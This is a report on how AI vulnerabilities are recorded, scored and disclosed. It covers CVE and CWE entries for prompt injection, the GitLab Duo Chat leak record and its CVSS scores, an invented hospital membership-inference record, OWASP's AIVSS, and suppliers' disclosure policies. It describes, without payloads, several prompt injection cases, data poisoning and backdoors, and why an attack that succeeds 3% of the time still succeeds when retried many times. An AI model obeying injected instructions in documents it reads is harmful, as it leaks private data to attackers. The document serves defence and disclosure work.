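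Two security companies favour better coverage of AI. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security* points out that if every researcher describes a poisoning attack differently, defenders find it harder to write detection rules and set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within trusted systems such as the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products that would have more to detect if there were more identifiers, so they aren't neutral either. The problem Zafran describes also has a simpler partial remedy, which is to agree on a name for each type of attack without assigning a CVE to each model.

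Assigning an identifier to a fault that nobody can fix has other drawbacks. Dempsey and Grotto noted that when contracts require suppliers to patch all known vulnerabilities, the parties often take this to mean those with CVE identifiers. A supplier could therefore be in breach as soon as the record appeared. The record could also help attackers, although it would add little for evasion, since the standard methods have been public for years.

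Gamblin argued to the forum in July that the CVE Program exists to solve a naming problem, and that more names don't by themselves make vulnerabilities harder to manage. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable similarly said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. Identifiers for models would do less harm if users treated identifiers this way, but the contracts that Dempsey and Grotto describe suggest that many users don't.

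### The working group and its playbook

The CVE Program's rules allow for AI in principle. At a workshop in October 2024, the program presented its new rules as technology-neutral, which the notes sum up as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). But the rules left CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to decide which problems in AI products qualified.

A group began discussing this question earlier in 2024. It planned only a few extra meetings, but these became regular, and in August the Board asked for a charter and a formal vote (CVE Program, 2024). By December the CVE AI Working Group had 30 members and was preparing a survey on which AI problems should receive identifiers. A Board member warned that if the Program didn't set limits soon, outside organisations might do it instead. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January describe the survey results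 as "surprisingly mixed", which didn't make setting limits easier.

The group then wrote a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October report that the playbook covers problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, and aims to clarify when they should receive a CVE identifier. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though "most" leaves room for exceptions.

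The Board did not decide at that meeting whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members also discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website, which may help CNAs more than another definition would. Earlier in the year, the CVE Program (2025) had reported plans to tag AI-related records so that users could find or filter them.

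CNAs have meanwhile made their own decisions. Unsafe loading is the easier case, because the faulty code belongs to a named product, such as PyTorch or vLLM. For prompt injection, CNAs have assigned identifiers to flaws in applications. One record, which CIRCL reproduces, concerns the code-hosting platform GitLab. In some versions, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). Another record concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program whose developers fixed the problem in version 2.53.0. Users of both products can install a newer version, as they would for any other vulnerability.

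OpenAI (2025) is stricter in its policy as a CNA, excluding jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels. It generally assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not to problems on its own servers. If the hospital's assistant depended on a model hosted by OpenAI, and the company fixed a serious vulnerability in the hosting software, the hospital would probably not see a CVE record for it. Google and Microsoft do publish such records for their cloud services, so the nature of hosted software alone can't explain the difference.

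### AI entries in the list of weakness types

CWE has gone further than CVE in recognising weaknesses specific to machine learning. Version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, included a view of weaknesses in AI products, CWE-1448. A view is a reading list for a particular audience, and MITRE forbids anyone to cite its number as the cause of a real vulnerability. This one brings together 17 weakness types. Thirteen are common in ordinary software, including the pathname mistake behind the hospital's upload bug and the unsafe deserialization behind PyTorch's loader problem. The other four are specific to AI:

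| CWE type | What the product does wrong | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It doesn't properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead automated recognition | The classifier calls an altered scan "healthy" |
| CWE-1426 | It doesn't sufficiently check a generative model's output against its policies | The assistant's summary reveals another patient's address |
| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts in a way that stops the model telling outside text from the developer's instructions | A user's message overrides the assistant's rules |
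| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause unacceptably many errors | The assistant invents drug doses because of a badly chosen setting |

CWE-1427 is the entry for prompt injection. MITRE places it under command injection, the older type of weakness in which outside text changes a command. In the entry, MITRE cautions that the root cause may be a different weakness if an application trusted a third-party source that it shouldn't have, as can happen when an attacker hides instructions in a document. The root cause of a jailbreak may also be a different weakness. A malicious referral letter is therefore a less certain example of CWE-1427 than a malicious message typed by the assistant's user, although MITRE also warns that any outside source may contain malicious text.

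CWE-1434 covers settings that a developer chooses when running a model, such as temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The hospital might set the temperature high to make the summaries read more naturally, and find that the assistant makes more mistakes. What counts as an "unacceptably high" error rate depends on the task, so MITRE accepts that a weakness can be a matter of degree. But if the hospital chose the setting itself, this would be a configuration error, which Spring and colleagues say doesn't receive a CVE identifier.

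All four entries describe what "the product" does. Even CWE-1039, the entry for evasion, describes a product that fails to detect or handle altered inputs, so a CNA could apply it either to a model or to the application around it. The researcher can therefore cite one of the entries as the flaw's type in her report, but the entries don't determine whether she can get an identifier.

MITRE admits that the list is unfinished. It has trouble separating common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, partly because research has concentrated on the attacks. CWE 5.0, dated 28 October 2026, updated the illustrative examples in CWE-1427 but not its definition. As of November, CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427.

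### How many CVE records concern AI?

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, estimated how much of the whole catalogue relates to AI. It classified some 1.57% of about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records concerned traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in machine learning libraries. The other 0.52%, or some 670 records, involved adversarial attacks on AI. Records of such attacks became more common from 2024, but several classes in the NIST taxonomy had little coverage.

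Maugeri classified the records with language models in an actor-critic arrangement, in which one agent proposes an answer and another checks it. This can catch careless errors, but both agents may misinterpret a record in the same way. Because relevant records are so rare, even a low error rate matters a great deal. If the system had wrongly flagged just 1% of the unrelated records, it would have produced about 1,260 false cases, well over half of the total it reported. The percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates.

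The 0.52% also doesn't show that attacks on models are rare, because the catalogue contains only what researchers report and CNAs accept. A CNA with a policy like OpenAI's rejects jailbreaks before they can be counted. The 670 records don't show that CNAs accept flaws in models either, since a prompt injection record for GitLab would presumably be among the adversarial cases even though it names an application. The study does suggest that someone who relies on CVE alone will learn mostly about bugs in AI software. Maugeri recommends more detailed records, and analyses that also use sources outside the catalogue.

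### ATLAS, AVID and the AI Incident Database

Besides the public vulnerability catalogue, a hospital can check other public collections for a flaw that a researcher has found in a model. MITRE ATLAS describes how attackers operate, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) describes flaws in AI systems, and the AI Incident Database describes events. For example, if someone planted a backdoor in a public X-ray model and a hospital sent a sick patient home because of it, ATLAS could cover the attacker's method, AVID could cover the flaw in the model, and the AI Incident Database could cover what happened to the patient.

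| Collection | What an entry records | What it could say about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's goal or technique | How attackers poison training data |
| AVID | A flaw in a dataset, model or system, including bias and poor performance | Which model has the backdoor |
| AI Incident Database | An event with actual, alleged or narrowly avoided harm | What happened to the patient and who ran the system |
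| CVE | A vulnerability in a named product | Which version of the weights to replace, if a CNA accepts it |

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS the most suitable of these sources for security teams' daily work, because teams can feed its entries into tools that already track attackers. It can help the hospital decide which attacks to test for, but the hospital can't tell from an entry about a technique whether its own model is affected.

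AVID comes closest to a CVE catalogue for models, since it gives each flaw an identifier and doesn't require an attacker or a broken security policy. It sorts flaws under security, ethics and performance, and by six stages of development from planning to deployment. But it is small, and in March 2026 Krawczyk and colleagues could see only 40 vulnerabilities in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, along with ten supporting reports, the latest from 2025. If a hospital searches AVID and doesn't find its model, that is therefore very little evidence that the model is safe.

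The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to a tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. Almost every entry has a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed or nearly harmed. Editors can also classify the cause, the kind of harm and the attacker's intent, but they do so inconsistently, and most reports lack these classifications. Someone looking for every incident caused by poisoned training data therefore has to read the reports instead of relying on the database's filters.

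## What should a vulnerability record contain?

Someone who reads a vulnerability record usually has a decision to make, such as whether to install an update, switch off a feature or warn the clinics. The record should tell her what she needs for that decision, but organisations disagree about what this is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. For a hospital's own records, eleven are probably enough:

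| Field | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|
| Affected system and version | Do we run this, and which version should we install? |
| Access route | Who could attack us: anyone online, a clinic with a login, or only staff? |
| Preconditions | Does the attack work in our setup, and can we remove a condition it needs? |
| Evidence and reproduction rate | Is the problem real, and how will we know that a fix worked? |
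| Impact | Who could suffer harm, and whom do we have to tell? |
| Severity | What do we deal with first? |
| Controls | What can we do today? |
| Remaining risk | Do we keep using the system? |
| Owner | Who has to act? |
| Status | Is there anything left to do? |
| Retest date | When does this record stop being reliable? |

The version is harder to state for a model than for ordinary software. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that people reach the same model through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through an API or inside other companies' products. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the location, which determines which laws apply. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

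A mistake in a record's affected-versions field can leave vulnerable machines undetected. One record that CIRCL reproduces, CVE-2025-64318, concerns a prompt injection flaw in a Salesforce programming tool. Its description lists all versions before 1.12.1 as affected, but a machine-readable field in the same record stops at 1.11.6. A scanning tool that relied on this field would treat the versions in between as safe.

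The access route is how the attacker reaches the system, for instance through a login at an outside clinic. Preconditions are whatever else has to be true for the attack to work, such as a doctor opening a summary. They need their own field because a defender can sometimes stop an attack by removing a precondition, even if nobody can fix the flaw.

### What GitLab's record says and omits

CVE-2024-3303 is a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) is the CVE Program's own copy of the record, and CIRCL's page reproduces it in full.

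| Field | What the public record says | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Affected system and version | GitLab EE from 16.0 and before 17.6.5, from 17.7 and before 17.7.4, from 17.8 and before 17.8.2 | The feature and the language model |
| Access route | Over the network, with a low-privilege account | Where the attacker puts the injected text |
| Preconditions | Another user has to take part | What that user has to do |
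| Evidence and reproduction rate | Links to two pages that required permission | How often the attack works |
| Impact | The contents of a private issue leak; the effect on integrity is also rated high | What the attacker could change |
| Severity | 6.4 out of 10, with the answers behind the score | The reasons for those answers |
| Controls | Install a corrected version | What to do until then |
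| Remaining risk | Nothing | Whether similar attacks still work |
| Owner | GitLab, as supplier and CNA | No important omission |
| Status | Corrected versions exist | How GitLab tested the correction |
| Retest date | Nothing | When to check again |

Debian's *CVE-2024-3303* marks that operating system's GitLab package as unaffected because the flaw is specific to GitLab's Enterprise Edition (EE). But the machine-readable product name in GitLab's record doesn't give an edition. cert.dk's *fkie_cve-2024-3303* (2025), a copy of the NVD's data, shows that the NVD's analysts added it. A tool that used only GitLab's product name could raise false alarms about other editions.

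The record serves its main purpose, since a customer running version 17.8.1 can see that she needs 17.8.2. It is much less useful to a customer who can't update this week, because it doesn't name the feature to switch off. That feature was Duo Chat, GitLab's AI assistant, according to the original report, *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024). The report is dated 15 March 2024, almost eleven months before the CVE record appeared. In it, joaxcar wrote that the attack worked about one time in three.

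Testers also need an attack's original success rate to judge whether a fix worked. Suppose an attack that succeeded one time in three fails three times in a row on the new version. If the fix had no effect, this would still happen with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The tester needs eight failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

A CVE record can include more detail than GitLab's does. The record for a prompt injection flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor, lists the version (1.10.7), mode (Write) and model (SWE-1) that the finder tested. It does not cover other combinations or list a corrected version.

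The GitLab case also shows why a corrected flaw needs a retest date. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* describes another prompt injection flaw, in Duo's code review feature, that could reveal private issues and affected EE versions 17.9 and later. GitLab had told customers to fix CVE-2024-3303 by installing 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 "or above". A customer who did so and later moved to 17.9 was exposed to a similar leak by another route, even if the first fix worked. A customer should repeat the test whenever the supplier lets an assistant read a new source of text.

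GitLab does describe the remaining risk for its agents in general in *Security threats in agentic systems*, which warns about agents that can reach sensitive systems, read untrusted content and act without approval. It also compares the strengths and risks of the environments where GitLab's agents can run. A link from the CVE record to a page like this would tell customers that the update removed one attack but other risks remain.

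### An invented record for the hospital

The hospital's internal record can be more detailed because outsiders won't read it. The record below and all its figures are invented. It describes membership inference by an outside clinic.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Affected system and version | X-ray classifier 1.7, identified by the hash of its weights |
| Access route | A login at an outside clinic; one query per scan |
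| Preconditions | The attacker has the patient's scan, has similar scans for training shadow models, and sees confidence scores |
| Evidence and reproduction rate | LiRA with 64 shadow models flagged 310 of 5,000 members (6.2%) and 20 of 20,000 non-members (0.1%) |
| Impact | Reveals that someone was a patient at the hospital |
| Severity | Medium, in the hospital's own judgement |
| Control | Retrained as version 1.8, with clipped gradients and a little noise |
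| Rate after the control | 20 of 5,000 members (0.4%), with the same share of non-members |
| Remaining risk | Still four times the rate of random guessing; no useful formal guarantee; attacks that need only labels not tested; accuracy down from 91.3% to 90.2% |
| Owner | Head of imaging software |
| Status | Reduced, not fixed |
| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier after retraining, a change to the scores or a relevant new attack |

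The two rates are comparable only because the tester kept the false-positive rate at 0.1%. If she had let it rise, she could have flagged more members without improving the attack. She also needed many non-members. With 1,000 instead of 20,000, a 0.1% rate would have allowed only one false flag, so her threshold would have depended on one unusual scan.

She had to train new shadow models with the same clipping and noise for the second test. Otherwise, the success rate might have fallen only because the old shadow models no longer resembled the hospital's classifier. The second rate is also uncertain, since 20 successes in 5,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

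Suppose a clinic checks 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. Before the control, it would flag 62 of those 1,000 and 99 other people, so 39% of its flags would be right. Afterwards, it would flag four of the 1,000 and 99 other people, so only 4% would be right. The hospital can use this result to decide whether losing 1.1 points of accuracy is acceptable.

If the status were "closed", an engineer might later remove the noise to regain some accuracy. The record lists the owner by job title because the person in that job may leave.

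### The GitLab flaw under CVSS

The severity field looks like the simplest one, since CVSS turns a few answers into a number. In version 3.1, the calculation for a vulnerability whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The score is the sum of the exploitability and impact subscores, limited to 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. AV describes where an attacker can attack from, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether another user has to take part. C, I and A describe the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each possible rating for these metrics has a fixed numerical value.

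GitLab answered that the attack works over a network (0.85), is highly complex (0.44), needs low privileges (0.62) and needs another user (0.62). It rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as high (0.56 each) and found no effect on availability (0). The calculation is therefore

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.18

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1] ≈ 5.18

The sum is 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4. The NVD's analysts scored the same flaw at 5.7, according to cert.dk's copy. They thought that the attack had low complexity, which raises the score, and no effect on integrity, which lowers it. Because the two differences partly cancel out, the scores look closer than the opinions behind them:

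| | High effect on integrity | No effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| High complexity | 6.4 (GitLab) | 4.8 |
| Low complexity | 7.3 | 5.7 (NVD) |

A reader who accepts one answer from GitLab and one from the NVD gets a score of either 4.8 or 7.3, and 7.3 is in the "high" band. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, requires in its *User Guide* that anyone who publishes a score also publish the answers behind it. Without those answers, readers could not see what GitLab and the NVD disagreed about.

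The NVD's answer on integrity is easier to defend, because the public description mentions only a leak. However, CISA recorded the flaw's technical impact as "total" in SSVC, a separate method that guides decisions with a few questions instead of a score. The NVD also seems to have had little information about the flaw. Its *CVE-2024-3303 Detail* (2025) gives the weakness type as "Insufficient Information", although GitLab had classified the flaw as CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection.

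The disagreement about complexity is more important for AI. Joaxcar's report rated the complexity as high because success depended on a well-written prompt and some luck with the language model. The NVD said it rated a different vulnerability's complexity as low because its analyst had found no race condition, no need for installation-specific secrets and no need to intercept traffic. By that standard, an attack that often fails by chance isn't complex. Both readings are reasonable because CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how often an attack works.

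CVSS 4.0 has a new metric called Attack Requirements. According to the security company Tarlogic, its value is "present" when an attack's success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. A language model's randomness could count as such a condition. But the only other value is "none", so an attack that works one time in three would get the same value as one that works one time in 3,000.

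The invented hospital record has the same problem. Its answers could reasonably be network access, low complexity, low privileges, no action by another user and a low effect on confidentiality, which gives a score of 4.3. The score stays the same when the attack's success rate falls from 6.2% to 0.4%, because none of these answers changes.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that CVSS does not account for business and regulatory consequences, and that people have to manually update the part that reflects changing conditions.

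### An attack that works 3% of the time

An attack with a 3% success rate may sound minor. But if the attacker can repeat it at no cost, and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.97ᵏ

If an attack succeeds on 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14% after five attempts, 46% after 20 and 95% after 100. For an attacker who can run a script overnight, the attack is almost as good as one that always works, so its severity score should be close to that of a reliable attack rather than 33 times lower.

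A control that makes each attempt less likely to succeed may not help much either. If it reduces the success rate from 3% to 0.3%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is still easy if attempts are free. Locking an account after five failures would help more, unless the attacker can open as many accounts as they like.

However, the attempts may not be independent. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. An ordinary image classifier gives the same scan the same label every time, so if an attack succeeds on three scans out of 100, repeating it unchanged on the other 97 won't help. A tester can tell the two cases apart by attacking each input several times. She should then record the number of inputs and the number of attempts on each separately, for example as "3 of 100 scans,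 ten attempts each".

Some attacks are also harder to repeat than others. The GitLab attack needed another user to take part, so the attacker couldn't run it 100 times overnight, and each attempt gave someone a chance to notice. But if an attacker injects an instruction into a document that many people's assistants read, every reader is a new attempt. At a 3% success rate, the attacker can expect about three victims from 100 readers.

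A vulnerability record should probably contain the usual severity score for a successful attack, along with the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts an attacker can make, the cost of each attempt, and whether attempts succeed independently of each other. A hospital, for example, can then calculate the risk for its own system, where the limit on attempts may be different.

### Scores designed for AI

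The most developed alternative is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP. It is meant for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions with software tools, so it wouldn't suit the X-ray classifier. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score *B* and adjusts it:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

- *F* is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover features such as autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and unpredictable behaviour.
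- *T* depends on whether attackers already use the flaw (1), a working demonstration exists (0.97) or the flaw is only theoretical (0.5).
- *M* is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks company information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the ten ratings add up to 7.5. With *T* at 0.97 and no effective controls, the score rises by (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, to 8.9. A flaw in an agent that acts alone can do more damage than the same flaw in a program that only displays text, so the increase is justified. OWASP sensibly advises that if most of a score comes from the increase, the owner should restrict the agent as well as patch the flaw.

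AIVSS is less helpful for deciding what to fix first. Eight of OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, across the medium, high and critical bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven of the eight are critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so these seven would have equal priority.

AIVSS also has no input for a measured success rate, so an attack that works 3% of the time can get the same score as one that works 90% of the time. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, but in the example above, increasing the rating for it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.2. A control can't reduce the score by more than a third, however much it lowers the success rate. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

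AIVSS is unfinished. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still described it as early-stage in mid-2026. AIVSS can't be applied directly to the GitLab flaw because it doesn't accept CVSS 3.1 scores and the NVD hasn't published a 4.0 score. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC for agents, which would help people choose an action instead of calculating a score.

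*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) proposes scoring a whole attack path instead of a single flaw, using healthcare as its example. It finds a representative CVE for each attack step and uses that record's exploitability values, or the worst case if several records fit. It then adjusts the complexity of later steps to account for the earlier steps that enable them, and rates the impact of the attacker's final goal. This would suit the hospital's letter assistant, where an injected instruction does little harm unless the assistant can also search records and send email. But the method relies on CVSS's categories, so it can't record a success rate either.

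Different scoring methods can also give the same attack different ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored attacks on language-model systems with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method that also considers the attacker's skill. One attack was rated medium under CVSS and low under OWASP. Two other attacks were rated medium with an OWASP score of 33.1 and high with a score of 32.1, probably because OWASP bases its rating on separate bands for likelihood and impact, and the second attack's impact was in a higher band. A record should therefore include the scoring method and its version as well as the score.

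### Model cards, system cards and datasheets

A vulnerability record describes one problem, but readers often need to know more about the affected system. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. A system card describes the whole product, including the filters and tools around the model, and reports the tests the supplier ran before release. A datasheet records who collected a dataset and why, how they labelled it, what uses they recommend and who maintains it.

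These documents can help the hospital fill in its records. If the model card for the general image model describes only tests on ordinary photographs, the hospital knows it has to test altered X-rays itself. A system card that reports prompt injection tests gives the hospital a rate to compare with its own, if the card also states how many attempts the testers made. A datasheet can show that a dataset is only a list of web addresses, which someone could poison by buying expired domains.

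The supplier chooses what to test and what to publish, and usually writes the card for a particular release. A warning that "the model may be vulnerable to prompt injection" is true of almost every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose a control. The hospital should link each vulnerability record to the card for the exact version it runs. If a later finding contradicts the card, the supplier should correct the card too, because new customers will probably read it before they search for vulnerabilities.

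### Public and restricted versions

GitLab released the details of CVE-2024-3303 in stages. In February 2025, both links in the public record led to pages that required permission. By August, the NVD's data no longer marked the GitLab page as restricted, but still marked the one on HackerOne, the platform that received the report. This gave customers time to update before the full attack became easy to find. For a learned fault without a patch, whoever restricts the details should set a date to review that decision.

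| Detail | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product, edition, feature and affected versions | Internal addresses and configuration |
| Attack | Access route and general preconditions | Working prompts, altered files and attack code |
| Evidence | Success rate, number of attempts and test date | Full test logs |
| Severity | Score, method and the answers behind it | Effects on particular customers |
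| Controls | What users can do, and what risk remains | Detection thresholds and untested gaps |
| Responsibility | A contact address | The responsible member of staff and the deadline |

The public version should include the success rate, because customers can't measure it without the method, and an attacker who has the method can measure it in a few attempts. The public version should usually name the feature too. GitLab had already disclosed in its record that the attack used prompt injection, so naming Duo Chat would probably have told attackers little, and customers who couldn't update would have known what to switch off.

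Some information shouldn't be in either version. The hospital's tester had to work out which 310 patients her attack identified, but the record needs only the count, because a list of the patients would reveal the same information as the attack. The clinics need even less. A notice to them could say that version 1.7 sometimes revealed whose scans the hospital had used for training, that version 1.8 makes this much harder but not impossible, and that they don't have to do anything.

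## How does a report reach the people who can act on it?

The hospital can warn its clinics because it knows who they are. The researcher who discovered that a general image model mislabels slightly altered images needs to reach the supplier and everyone who built a classifier on that model, including the hospital, but she doesn't know most of them. Other suppliers' models may have the same fault.

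A report in coordinated disclosure goes through six stages: discovery, intake, validation, notice to other affected parties, mitigation and publication. All six are routine for the hospital's upload bug, but a learned fault can complicate each one.

### From discovery to publication

When the researcher finds the flaw, she saves the altered images, the model's answers, the model's version and the number of attempts. She should also save the date if the supplier hosts the model. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of hosted models often can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the supplier has changed the model.

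The person reporting the vulnerability finds the supplier's reporting address and sends the report. Someone at the supplier then has to pass it to the right team. Security engineers may not know what to do with a report about wrong labels, and the people who train the model may never look at the security inbox.

The supplier then validates the report by repeating the attack. If the attack works 3% of the time and an engineer tries it ten times, there is a 74% chance that she never sees it succeed. She may then reject a correct report. The researcher should state the success rate and how many attempts a fair test needs, about 100 in this case.

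The next stage is to notify others. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that someone who finds a problem in one model doesn't usually check whether other suppliers share it. CERT/CC, which the institute runs, can check for them. It receives reports through a platform called VINCE, reviews them and, where warranted, arranges disclosure with the affected suppliers. It can also issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes.

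Two early cases had rather arbitrary outcomes. CERT/CC published a note about Cylance's antivirus product, which researchers had fooled with strings from a video game, but the fault didn't get a CVE identifier. A fault in Proofpoint's email filter did get one, although Cattell and colleagues observe that an attacker needed a great many classified examples and their scores to build a useful copy of the filter.

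Reporting a vulnerability to a company doesn't guarantee a response either. One research team told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their language models. The team heard little back, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

Mitigation takes longer because correcting a model doesn't correct the models customers have already built from it. If the supplier retrains its image model, the hospital has to start again from the new weights, train on its own X-rays and repeat its tests, and every other customer has to do the same with its own data. In the meantime, they need controls that limit the risk, and CSET recommends that disclosures emphasise these over patches.

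The last stage is publication, often 90 days after the private report. Researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat its training data told OpenAI privately and published 90 days later. Some finders give advance notice only for certain problems. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises it in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for security vulnerabilities that are clearly defined, open to harmful use in the near term and possible to fix. The altered images might not meet the last condition, since retraining may only make the attack less successful. The policy puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate category.

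### Informing users and sending a working attack

CSET also recommends telling users and their security managers about a vulnerability, not just the supplier, because users will have to choose the controls. It wants finders to provide working demonstrations of their attacks more often.

A hospital can usually find out whether a reported fault affects its ordinary software by looking up the version number. That doesn't work for a classifier it has trained further, because the extra training may have reduced the fault or made it worse. The hospital has to run the reported attack on its own classifier to find out.

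A working attack is also useful to criminals. CSET considered this a small risk because attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. This reasoning is more convincing for altered images, which a camera or resizing can spoil, than for prompt injection. The attack on GitLab's assistant, a commercial product, worked about one time in three, according to its finder.

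The researcher could compromise by sending the hospital a fixed set of altered images without sharing the program that generates them. If these images fool the hospital's classifier, the hospital knows the classifier is vulnerable. If they don't, the hospital still can't be sure the classifier is safe, because an attacker could make new images specifically for it.

### What 264 suppliers accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI suppliers. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security reports, at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. The share without a channel was 8% among companies that develop large models and 68% among suppliers of data science and machine learning platforms.

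The researchers then counted how often policies placed each kind of AI problem in or out of scope:

| Problem | Mentions that accept it | All mentions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Evasion | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

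Most of the 264 suppliers say nothing about any of these problems, so the percentages look more reassuring than they are. A supplier whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report, though. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

Policies most often accepted a problem when they described it by its result. For instance, all nine mentions of unauthorised access to data accepted it. If the researcher finds that a malicious letter makes an assistant reveal another patient's record, she should probably mention the leaked record in the title of her report and explain the prompt injection further down.

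About 40% of the suppliers run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for these as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Why suppliers keep the scope narrow

The most common reason suppliers gave for excluding a problem, mentioned by eight of them, was that it had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the behaviour was expected of a model. Others said that they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably (five), that the risk was low (four) or that they couldn't patch them (two).

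Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first point is reasonable when users trick a chatbot into being rude to them, but much weaker when the forbidden answer helps them hurt someone else. Poor reproducibility is also a bad reason to reject a report outright, since an attacker who can try 100 times doesn't need a reliable attack.

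OpenAI says that problems with model behaviour don't suit a bounty because nobody can fix them directly. This is a better argument, because a company could pay repeatedly for examples of a problem it already knows about. But it is only a reason not to pay for reports, and companies can still read them. OpenAI is one of eight suppliers that send such reports to a separate, unpaid channel. Anthropic has instead expanded its bounty because it believes safeguards will improve with attention.

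A narrow scope excludes many publicly reported problems. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these suppliers, but only 5% of the suppliers accepted reports about them. News coverage probably inflates the 41%, because journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a leak that was quietly fixed. The researchers want suppliers at least to track these problems and share the data, even if they keep them out of scope.

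### Disclosing flaws that have no attacker

Cattell and colleagues propose a full disclosure process for flaws such as bias. They say these flaws now mostly become known through journalists, lawsuits and complaints on social media, after they have harmed people. Victims without money or publicity may get no hearing.

In their process, the supplier first publishes an extended model card. It states what the model is for, how accurate it should be, and which known faults the supplier can't or won't fix in the next year. A report would then go through these steps:

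1. The finder submits inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The supplier checks that the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour really violates the card.
3. If the supplier rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel may examine confidential data that the supplier won't show the finder.
4. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the examples and regularly tests later versions on them.

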